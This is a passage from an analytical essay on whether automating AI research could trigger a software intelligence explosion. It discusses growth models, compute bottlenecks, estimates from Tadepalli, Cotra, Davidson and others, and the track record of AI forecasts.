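The value 0.7 comes from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which applies an equation of the same form to technology as a whole and bases labour's weight on its share of American research spending. AI research uses an unusually large amount of computing, so its value of *a* may well be lower.

Taken literally, the top row implies infinitely many doublings in under four years. Some limit that the model leaves out, perhaps training time, would have to prevent that. The sixth doubling would take only three months, about as long as one of the largest pretraining runs.

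Even if growth slows with each doubling of S, automation may make it much faster at first. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that fully automating AI research would initially make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median estimate of 8. (Forethought is a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI.) If growth became eight times as fast and then slowed by 24% with each doubling, it would return to its old rate only after S had improved about 180-fold.

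### Estimating the threshold from past progress

Researchers can estimate the ratio of λ to β from historical growth rates. If software and research effort have both grown at steady rates, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. The ratio then equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort.

Tadepalli estimates that each year AI has become about 2.5 times as efficient and the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these growth rates on a logarithmic scale is 1.07, which means that each doubling of research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the twofold gain that a self-sustaining loop needs. The 95% range for the ratio is 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli also lists earlier estimates of the ratio from other studies, including 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 for computer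 vision, and 1.89 for language models. Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* likewise found that software probably improves faster than the number of researchers grows.

Comparing software progress with headcount growth attributes all the progress to labour, although experiment compute was growing too. Suppose experiment compute grew 4.1-fold a year, like the training compute of notable models, and contributed as much to research as labour did. Total research effort would then have grown faster than headcount, and Tadepalli's ratio would fall from 1.07 to about 0.8. With compute fixed, only labour's half of that ratio would remain, about 0.4, which is far below the threshold of 1. Tadepalli's paper deliberately leaves out experiment compute to study when AI labour can replace human labour.

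The simple model assumes that enough weak researchers can do anything a strong one can. Tadepalli considers this implausible for AI research, and therefore separates efficiency, the amount of work AI does per unit of compute, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit overall progress. Improving capability alone spreads the same amount of AI labour over more tasks.

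An explosion needs both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Tadepalli's capability estimate, 3.45, is well above the threshold of 1, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle. But the capability estimate assumes that a model can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer. In practice, models fail some shorter tasks and complete some longer ones, and agents do worst on work that needs judgement, so people may remain necessary for longer than the estimate implies.

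Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the published ranges. An explosion occurred in 49% of the runs, but Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability that one will happen. The result depends mostly on how fast efficiency has been improving, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

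### From twice the pace to ten times the labour

Cotra works backwards from METR's estimate that Anthropic improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Cotra asks how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce that speed-up.

| What speeds up | Assumption behind the step | How many times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Overall progress | METR's estimate is roughly right | 2 |
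| Software progress | Training compute grows no faster than before | 2–3 |
| Research labour, at the start | Labour and experiment compute count equally, and only labour has sped up | 4–9 |
| Research labour, now | The faster pace has used up some of the easier ideas | about 10 |

Capability depends on both software and training compute. If only software progress has sped up, it must have sped up by more than overall progress has. For example, if the two used to contribute equally, software progress would have to triple in speed for overall progress to double. Cotra estimates the software speed-up at 2.5 to 3 times, then widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain.

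The next step is to square the number, because with a = 0.5 and λ = 1, software progress rises with the square root of labour. Tripling progress therefore takes nine times the labour. The last step is to allow for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 1 and software is already 20% further along than it would have been, keeping up the same pace takes 1.44 times as much labour, so a sevenfold uplift in labour would have to be about tenfold instead.

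A tenfold uplift here means doing all the work ten times as fast, not only the coding. That speedup is worth more than ten times the staff, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done as one person.

Cotra notes that the result is close to the twelvefold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. But those polls are weak evidence, and the calculation is sensitive to the weight given to labour. If that weight, a, is 0.7, tripling software progress would take less than five times the labour instead of nine times.

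The assumption about experiment compute is also disputed. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its experiment compute along with AI's help, because researchers who work faster have more ideas to test. Counting that expansion lowers AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half. If labour and experiment compute had each tripled, software progress would have tripled without anything close to a tenfold uplift. METR ruled out faster growth only in training compute, which is separate from experiment compute.

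### Can labour replace compute?

In the growth model, a company with fixed compute can reach any level of research effort by adding enough researchers. This may be too optimistic, because ideas eventually need testing, and at some point extra researchers might only lengthen the queue for chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

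Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. A more general formula for research effort is

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

where γ is compute's weight. When σ is exactly 1, this becomes the L^a × K^(1−a) of the growth model. When σ is below 1, a fixed supply of compute puts a ceiling on effort, however much labour a company adds. If effort starts at 1 and compute stays fixed, more labour raises it as follows:

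| σ | Compute's weight | Effort with 10 times the labour | With 100 times | With unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 3.1 | 3.9 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 30 | no ceiling |

The second and third rows are almost equal at ten times the labour, although one is close to its ceiling and the other has none. A company could therefore get a large speed-up from AI labour but be unable to tell whether the next tenfold increase in labour would triple its research effort again or raise it by about a quarter.

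The threshold also depends on σ. If σ is above 1, labour can do almost everything, and growth accelerates whenever λ exceeds β, whatever labour's weight. If σ is below 1, growth accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed group of human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) considers that fairly implausible.

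Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If computing is a good substitute for researchers, companies should have responded by using much more computing per employee. They did, and the estimate was 2.58. At that value, a company uses about six times as much computing per employee when wages double relative to the price of computing.

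But raw compute may be the wrong input to measure, because an experiment near the scale of frontier models needs more calculations as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu also estimated σ using the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute, and got −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

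The two results differ because the price of a calculation fell while the price of a frontier-scale experiment rose faster than wages. In both versions, companies shifted their spending from staff to computing. When computing is measured in calculations, they were buying more of an input that was getting cheaper, as one would expect if computing can substitute for staff. But they were also spending a growing share on experiments as those got more expensive, so measuring computing in experiments suggests companies couldn't do without it.

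We can't tell from the data which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. As they acknowledge, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed, which badly weakens the second estimate. The first estimate is also insecure, because it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below the line between substitutes and complements, when they calculated compute prices differently.

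The tests of Transformer modifications suggest that both versions are partly right. Small experiments could rule out many bad ideas, but they did not reveal that HybridNorm would collapse in a larger model.

Researchers also disagree about how long a software-driven acceleration could last. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* forecasts several tenfold improvements in software, while Erdil and Barnett (2025) doubt that an explosion would continue beyond one.

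### Methods that need scale

Fixed compute could slow progress even if researchers had enough of it for their experiments, because some methods help only in large models. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grew with the size of the training run. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues imply that, as computing budgets grew between 2017 and 2025, better algorithms made training about 21,400 times as efficient. With training runs held at 10¹⁸ calculations, tiny by current standards, the gain would have been only about 155-fold, with efficiency doubling every 13 months instead of every seven. Nearly all of that smaller gain would have come from the switch to the Transformer.

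This matters for the threshold because an estimate of 1.2 for the ratio of λ to β, based on the faster trend, would fall to about 0.65 with the slower one.

The true dependence on scale may be larger, because Gundlach and colleagues treated mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each token, as a twofold gain at every size. Forethought cites one later study that found a sevenfold gain at 10²² calculations and another that found a 20-fold gain at 10²⁰. Both found that the gain grows with computing, though they disagree about its size. By contrast, filtering low-quality text out of the training data may help small models but become useless or harmful in very large training runs.

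These comparisons concern pretraining loss. Reinforcement learning probably depends on scale too, but Forethought knows of no clean measurement of this. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most software progress has come from better data. If so, past trends would be weaker evidence of how quickly AI could find new algorithms.

Scale-dependent methods don't rule out an explosion. If each level of compute makes new methods useful, today's much larger budgets may allow many that researchers haven't found yet. AI researchers could then work through them without more compute. Such methods might also be easier to recognise. Forethought argues that even a badly built Transformer would clearly beat an LSTM today, whereas a well-tuned rival or a lucky run can hide a small advantage in a small model.

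So the timing of automated research may matter as much as its quality. Automation would bring more progress soon after a large expansion of computing than at a scale where people have already found most of the good methods. We can't tell from past trends how many methods remain to be found at today's scale.

### Davidson's three stages

METR's findings at Anthropic provide some new evidence on these disputes. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes the feedback loop in three steps. A more capable model, as measured by a capabilities index, supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, which then produces a more capable model.

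Davidson's view changed most on the link between capability and labour. A moderate rise in the index seems to have produced a large rise in the amount of good research work AI can do. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, similarly conclude that each extra point on the index must recently have multiplied AI's contribution to software research by more than before.

Davidson thinks the findings rule out the strongest bottleneck views about how labour affects total effort. If compute were already the limiting input, faster labour would have made little difference, yet progress roughly doubled. The table for σ provides limited support for this. With σ at 0.5 and equal weights, effort could never more than double, which is too little to explain the 2.5- to threefold rise in software progress that Cotra's calculation requires. Giving compute a weight of a quarter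 would allow a rise that large.

A bottleneck could therefore still appear somewhat later, and Davidson always considered this the most plausible kind. Progress could also slow if it depends on methods that need larger training runs. METR found no obvious bottleneck ahead, which Davidson counts as some evidence against this. But METR was looking at a company that keeps adding compute, while the question here is what would happen if compute stopped growing.

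Davidson's conclusion about labour also depends on AI having caused most of the acceleration. Tadepalli's objection, published two weeks later, weakens that conclusion. If Anthropic increased its experiment compute while also getting more help from AI, its progress doesn't show how much labour can achieve without more compute.

Davidson made a smaller change to the link between effort and capability. Some of the recent acceleration came from new methods, such as reinforcement learning, that made progress easier for a given amount of effort. Progress did get faster, so someone who doubts that AI supplied much extra labour has to attribute more of the speedup to these methods. In the growth model, that means assuming higher returns to research rather than a larger increase in research effort.

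Davidson considers an explosion more likely than before but thinks it "could go either way". Davidson also expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast, even if the pace doesn't keep rising afterwards.

### Getting more from each experiment

AI could ease a compute bottleneck by choosing experiments better. If 5 of every 100 ideas are useful, a laboratory that tests them all runs 20 experiments for each useful idea. If an AI system first reviewed the list and kept 80% of the useful ideas but only 30% of the useless ones, the laboratory would run about 8, as if it had about 2.5 times as much compute for experiments. It would miss one useful idea in five, but AI could make up for this by generating more ideas to review.

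For growth to accelerate, though, selection would have to keep improving as software did. With β = 1, λ = 1.2 and a = 0.5, the number of useful ideas per experiment would have to rise by more than about 59% with every doubling of S. If 5% of experiments test a useful idea today, perfect selection would raise that number at most 20-fold, and the laboratory would reach that limit after six or seven doublings. Any further gains would have to come from finding more valuable ideas or using fewer resources per experiment.

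Smaller experiments could make a large difference. Whitfill and Wu point out that if researchers could predict a frontier model's behaviour from runs a thousandth the size, they could run a thousand times as many experiments. Their conditions for an intelligence explosion wouldn't change if this ability stayed fixed. But if AI systems kept getting better at it, they would learn more from the same compute with each improvement, until they were limited by effects that only appear in large models.

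Some evidence suggests that AI can choose well between research ideas. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which AI systems predicted which of two ideas would do better on benchmarks, in some cases more accurately than human experts. But choosing between two ideas is easier than finding five good ones among a hundred. In Anthropic's test on real research sessions, Claude often improved on a researcher's bad decisions but seldom on good ones. In InnovationEval, Fable 5.1 gave up on an effective method after a few disappointing runs.

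None of these tests measured how much compute better choices of experiments would save. A company could measure this by comparing the experiment compute it uses per improvement that reaches a frontier model, with and without AI choosing the experiments. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track how they divide their compute, which would provide some of the data.

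## What does this imply for forecasts of rapid capability growth?

The evidence from 2026 makes it more likely that AI will take over most AI research within a few years, but it is weaker evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. METR's findings at Anthropic greatly changed Davidson's view of how soon AI could automate the research, but only moderately changed Davidson's view of what would follow. Many forecasts combine both claims, so it helps to ask what each forecaster assumes about failed experiments, open-ended research and compute.

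### Forecasts of fast progress

Cotra gave the shortest of the main forecasts on 6 November 2026, the day after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra wrote, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year". (Superintelligence usually means AI far better than the best people at nearly everything.)

A simple series shows how a forecast can get that short. Suppose the pace doubles each time Anthropic makes as much progress as it used to make in a year. Anthropic already moves at about twice its old pace, so the next step takes six months, the one after it three months, and so on. The infinite series adds up to one year. If each step raised the pace by only 20%, the series would add up to three years. If the steps didn't raise the pace at all, Anthropic would keep making as much progress each year as it used to make in two.

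The conclusion depends almost entirely on the "if", which is why Cotra calls the extrapolation naive. Cotra also calls the tenfold speed-up of research labour behind the argument very uncertain. That figure covers everything a researcher does, including thinking, so Cotra doesn't treat open-ended research as a separate obstacle. Cotra accounts for failed experiments only through a gradual rise in the work each improvement takes, and assumes that extra labour can partly make up for limited compute.

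The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses more explicit models. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) described a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

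The forecasters reached similar dates by several methods. Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Using self-reported uplift gave mid-2028, and using Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gave late 2027. Their full model gave a median of February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate of AI's contribution. These results agree partly because most of them use the same company's data, so an error in that data would shift several dates at once.

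A researcher with better research taste runs fewer experiments that fail, so the group assumes that AI's judgement will keep improving. But judgement was what agents lacked in the open-ended tests of 2026. The group's forecast doesn't require unlimited compute, though, and its straight-line version doesn't require any further speedup from automation.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, made a slower forecast in May 2026. In *Import AI 455*, he put the chance that AI could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He argues that most AI research is the hard work of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and that AI can already do much of that engineering. In one test he cites, agents trained small open models to score 25 to 28%, while versions trained by people scored 51%.

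On this view, failed experiments are not a major obstacle, because AI can automate the work of running variations. Clark concedes that AI can't yet invent radical new ideas but doubts that it needs to. He expects the first demonstration on a smaller model, since frontier models cost far more and take many people to build.

The concentration of past gains is partly evidence against him. Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of their estimated efficiency gain to just two changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla scaling rule. But the Chinchilla rule came from careful measurement rather than a radical idea.

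In October 2025, Sam Altman said OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it might fail completely. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached the first goal. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, put only a 43% chance on the announcement meeting a stricter definition that requires autonomy. There is even more room to dispute whether the second goal has been met. That goal shows what OpenAI is trying to build, but a company can choose a target date without estimating how many experiments will fail or how much compute they will need.

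Pachocki wrote in November 2026 that an avalanche of fundamental advances like the one in mathematics could "conceivably" come to pretraining as soon as 2027, but he gave no probability. The comparison assumes that AI can search for training methods much as it searches for proofs, although each promising method still has to work in noisy trials on larger and larger models.

### Reasons to expect less

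Arvind Narayanan, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues don't expect explosive progress from AI that is good only at tasks whose results can be checked. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they describe two possibilities. If developers easily remove the remaining obstacles to automated research, better AI will bring dramatic returns. If many obstacles remain, the slowest part of the work will limit the pace of progress.

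How much this matters depends on how much of the research stays slow. If AI did half the work a hundred times as fast and the other half took as long as before, research would go about twice as fast. If AI did 90% of the work a hundred times as fast, research would go about nine times as fast, which most people would call explosive. The argument therefore supports a slow forecast only if a large share of the work is hard to automate.

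Some obstacles may also be unknown today because AI development hasn't reached them yet. Few people foresaw how important reinforcement learning environments would become, or that data centres would need new energy infrastructure. Compute or the time needed to collect data from real-world experiments could be another such limit. The group calls its findings tentative and doesn't yet know whether faster progress requires open-ended research.

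The AI researcher Nathan Lambert accepts more of the optimists' case. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he expects models to be superhuman at running large GPU systems within a few years, which would make experiments far easier. He doubts that this will make the models very different in kind, and he thinks good ideas will become more valuable as the engineering gets easier. Lambert and Clark agree that AI will do the engineering, but they disagree about how much of the remaining progress depends on ideas that engineering alone won't produce.

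### Does trial and error make progress slow?

Progress can be fast even if most experiments fail, as long as developers run enough of them. Developers were already working by trial and error when the length of the tasks that models can complete began growing about tenfold a year.

Reliance on trial and error makes it hard to predict when advances will happen. Suppose a team needs one particular breakthrough and has a 2% chance of finding it each month. The team has a 10% chance of succeeding within about five months, a 50% chance within about 34 months, and a 10% chance of still not having found it after nine and a half years.

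If the team makes ten times as many independent attempts each month, each of these waits becomes about ten times shorter. The team then has an even chance of success after three and a half months, and the unlucky case takes just under a year. The longest plausible wait is still more than 20 times the shortest, so a forecaster should expect delays and sudden jumps at either rate. The length of the delays depends on how many useful trials the team can run.

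Failed experiments slow progress only when later work has to wait for their results. A laboratory with enough chips can test 100 ideas in parallel and learn which ones failed in the same week. Steps that must follow one another are harder to speed up. If a small trial takes a week, a larger one takes a month and the final pretraining run takes three months, a new idea needs over four months to reach a finished model, however many researchers work on it. Changes to later training or to the harness can skip the pretraining run.

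The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel goes further in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), arguing that AI research suits this kind of search better than mathematics does. Mathematicians mostly want understanding, so working through random conjectures has limited value to them. An AI company mainly cares whether a training method works, and would gain a lot from a system that kept trying combinations of known ideas. Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and superintelligence by 2030. His main example is an AI system that solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours.

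Patel also describes AI researcher Sholto Douglas's argument that people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier, because many already knew about attention. A system that connects ideas from neighbouring fields might find other combinations that everyone has missed. But it's much easier to identify the right pieces once you know the answer. Before 2017, attention was one of many ideas that looked promising, and each combination would have needed its own training run to test.

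Trial and error in AI research will probably go more slowly than in mathematics, because training methods are harder to check than proofs, but it could still go much faster than it does today.

### Will the recent acceleration continue?

A recent acceleration also does not by itself mean that progress will keep accelerating. A new method can raise capability or speed up progress once without making later methods easier to find.

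Using the rates from Anthropic's internal index, about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 since, the main possibilities would look like this:

| What happened | Gain after six months | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single jump, then the old pace | 7.5 | 15 | 30 |
| A single change of pace | 14.5 | 29 | 58 |
| The pace keeps doubling every year | 17 | 42 | 126 |

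After six months, the steady fast pace and the doubling pace differ by less than three points, which is hard to detect. dprkay notes that some pairs of data points in METR's chart differ by 1.6 to 1.7 points even though they appear to be versions of the same model. After two years the gap would be obvious, but by then a forecast would be of little use to anyone who needed to prepare.

Reinforcement learning shows how a method can temporarily speed up progress. If a company raises the share of training compute it uses for reinforcement learning from 2% to 50%, reinforcement learning gets 25 times as much compute even though the total hasn't changed. The company can't repeat that increase. It can then add more compute to reinforcement learning only as fast as the total grows or as it takes compute from other stages.

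nostalgebraist reads the history of OpenAI and Anthropic in much this way. If AI help were compounding, one might expect OpenAI, which sped up in 2024, to have sped up again since, but its public models show only one doubling of pace. The charts have only a few noisy points for each company, though.

The effect of a one-off change can also last longer than sceptics expect. When reasoning models arrived in 2024, forecasters had to decide whether progress would return to its earlier pace, and Epoch AI found that it didn't. A new method can take years to exploit fully, and people can find another in the meantime.

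Benjamin Todd, a writer who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, considered the same question in spring 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the earlier trend on Anthropic's index. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, he said the most likely explanations were chance and an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't repeat. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggested it was about five times as large.

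That was a sensible reading of one data point, but later evidence has weakened it. Anthropic's unreleased models kept improving quickly, and METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. A one-off benefit from reinforcement learning or coding agents remains possible.

OpenAI's pretraining record shows how much a forecast can depend on the choice of trend. Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, and expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Getting from 0.76 to that range would take about five or six months at the rate Cotra and Denain measured after early 2026, but about three years at the earlier rate. If gw is right that OpenAI was catching up on two years of delayed work, the true figure is probably between the two.

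### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (October 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Todd found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that anyone who had read the leaders' six-month predictions as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

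His own forecasts were faster than most, and several were still too slow:

| Question | Other forecasters | Todd | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Mostly lower than Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, end of 2026 | Lower than Todd on average | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | About 3 hours | 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
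| AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 (median of researchers) | 7% chance by December 2027 | September 2026 |
| Annualised AI revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters, for OpenAI and Anthropic) | $225 billion (frontier companies) | $100 billion by July 2026 (OpenAI and Anthropic) |

Todd attributes many of his misses to often guessing halfway between the old trend and the faster trend of 2024, because in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster one would last. He also underestimated how quickly a low score can rise. Benchmark scores tend to grow exponentially at first, so going from 10% to 20% takes about as long as going from 2% to 4%.

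A record like this can show that a group has been biased in one direction, and that skill at forecasting politics didn't carry over to AI. It contains less information than the number of questions suggests, because one wrong assumption about the trend can cause a dozen misses. People who always expect fast progress will also score well when progress is fast, even if their reasons are bad.

The record of past forecasts can't settle whether AI progress will compound, because forecasts of an intelligence explosion can't be checked yet. The record also covers mostly benchmarks and revenue. Most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd thinks they were right.

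*AI 2027* shows that a forecast can be too fast on one measure and too slow on another. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised this to about 75%. Yet by November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's contribution to research at Anthropic was five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario was also not a median forecast, since its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year but thought a later date more likely than not.

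Even a careful forecast can become outdated within months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, the forecasters changed their dates little and felt somewhat more confident (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Less than three months later, they found that even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up as large as the one METR's report implied.

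Others who follow the subject closely made the same mistake. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Cotra, who placed third among more than 400 entrants in a 2025 forecasting survey according to Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time*, has also written about underestimating AI. Good forecasters can correct for this, but after repeatedly underestimating progress they could also overcorrect.

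### Comparing the methods

Forecasters mostly extend a trend, model the feedback loop or assign weights to several scenarios. Each method suits a different purpose:

| Method | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a trend | The next six to twelve months | Different curves can fit the same data |
| Modelling the feedback loop | Finding which assumptions matter most | Uncertain inputs can produce precise dates |
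| Weighting scenarios | Plans that must work in several futures | The weights depend on judgement |

Extrapolating a trend requires the fewest assumptions about causes, but the forecast can depend heavily on the choice of curve. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. These two data points are too few to establish how the share will grow. If it keeps growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 90% around the end of 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve through the same two points, it will reach 90% in February 2027. If the remaining work needs judgement that AI lacks, it may level off long before 90%.

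A model of the feedback loop can include factors that a trend leaves out, such as limited compute or ideas getting harder to find. It is most informative when the forecaster changes one input at a time. When Lifland and colleagues required their model to match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026, its median forecast was February 2027. Requiring it also to match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the forecast later, because fewer of the runs that matched both had such fast growth. This result is better evidence that measuring uplift is important than that the exact month is right.

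A forecaster can use scenarios to combine both methods rather than rely on one. For example, a forecaster might give illustrative weights to the three possibilities in the table of Anthropic's index, with 30% for the old pace, 50% for the steady fast pace and 20% for continued doubling. If the chances of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 were 10%, 50% and 95% in these scenarios, the overall chance would be 47%.

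Suppose that a year later the index has risen by about 42 points, a result the forecaster thinks had a 1% chance under the old pace, 10% under the steady fast pace and 40% under continued doubling. The weights shift to about 2%, 38% and 60%, and the overall chance of automation by the end of 2028 rises to 76%. A rise of 15 points would instead lower that chance sharply. Writing down the weights and expected results in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that any outcome fits the favoured scenario.
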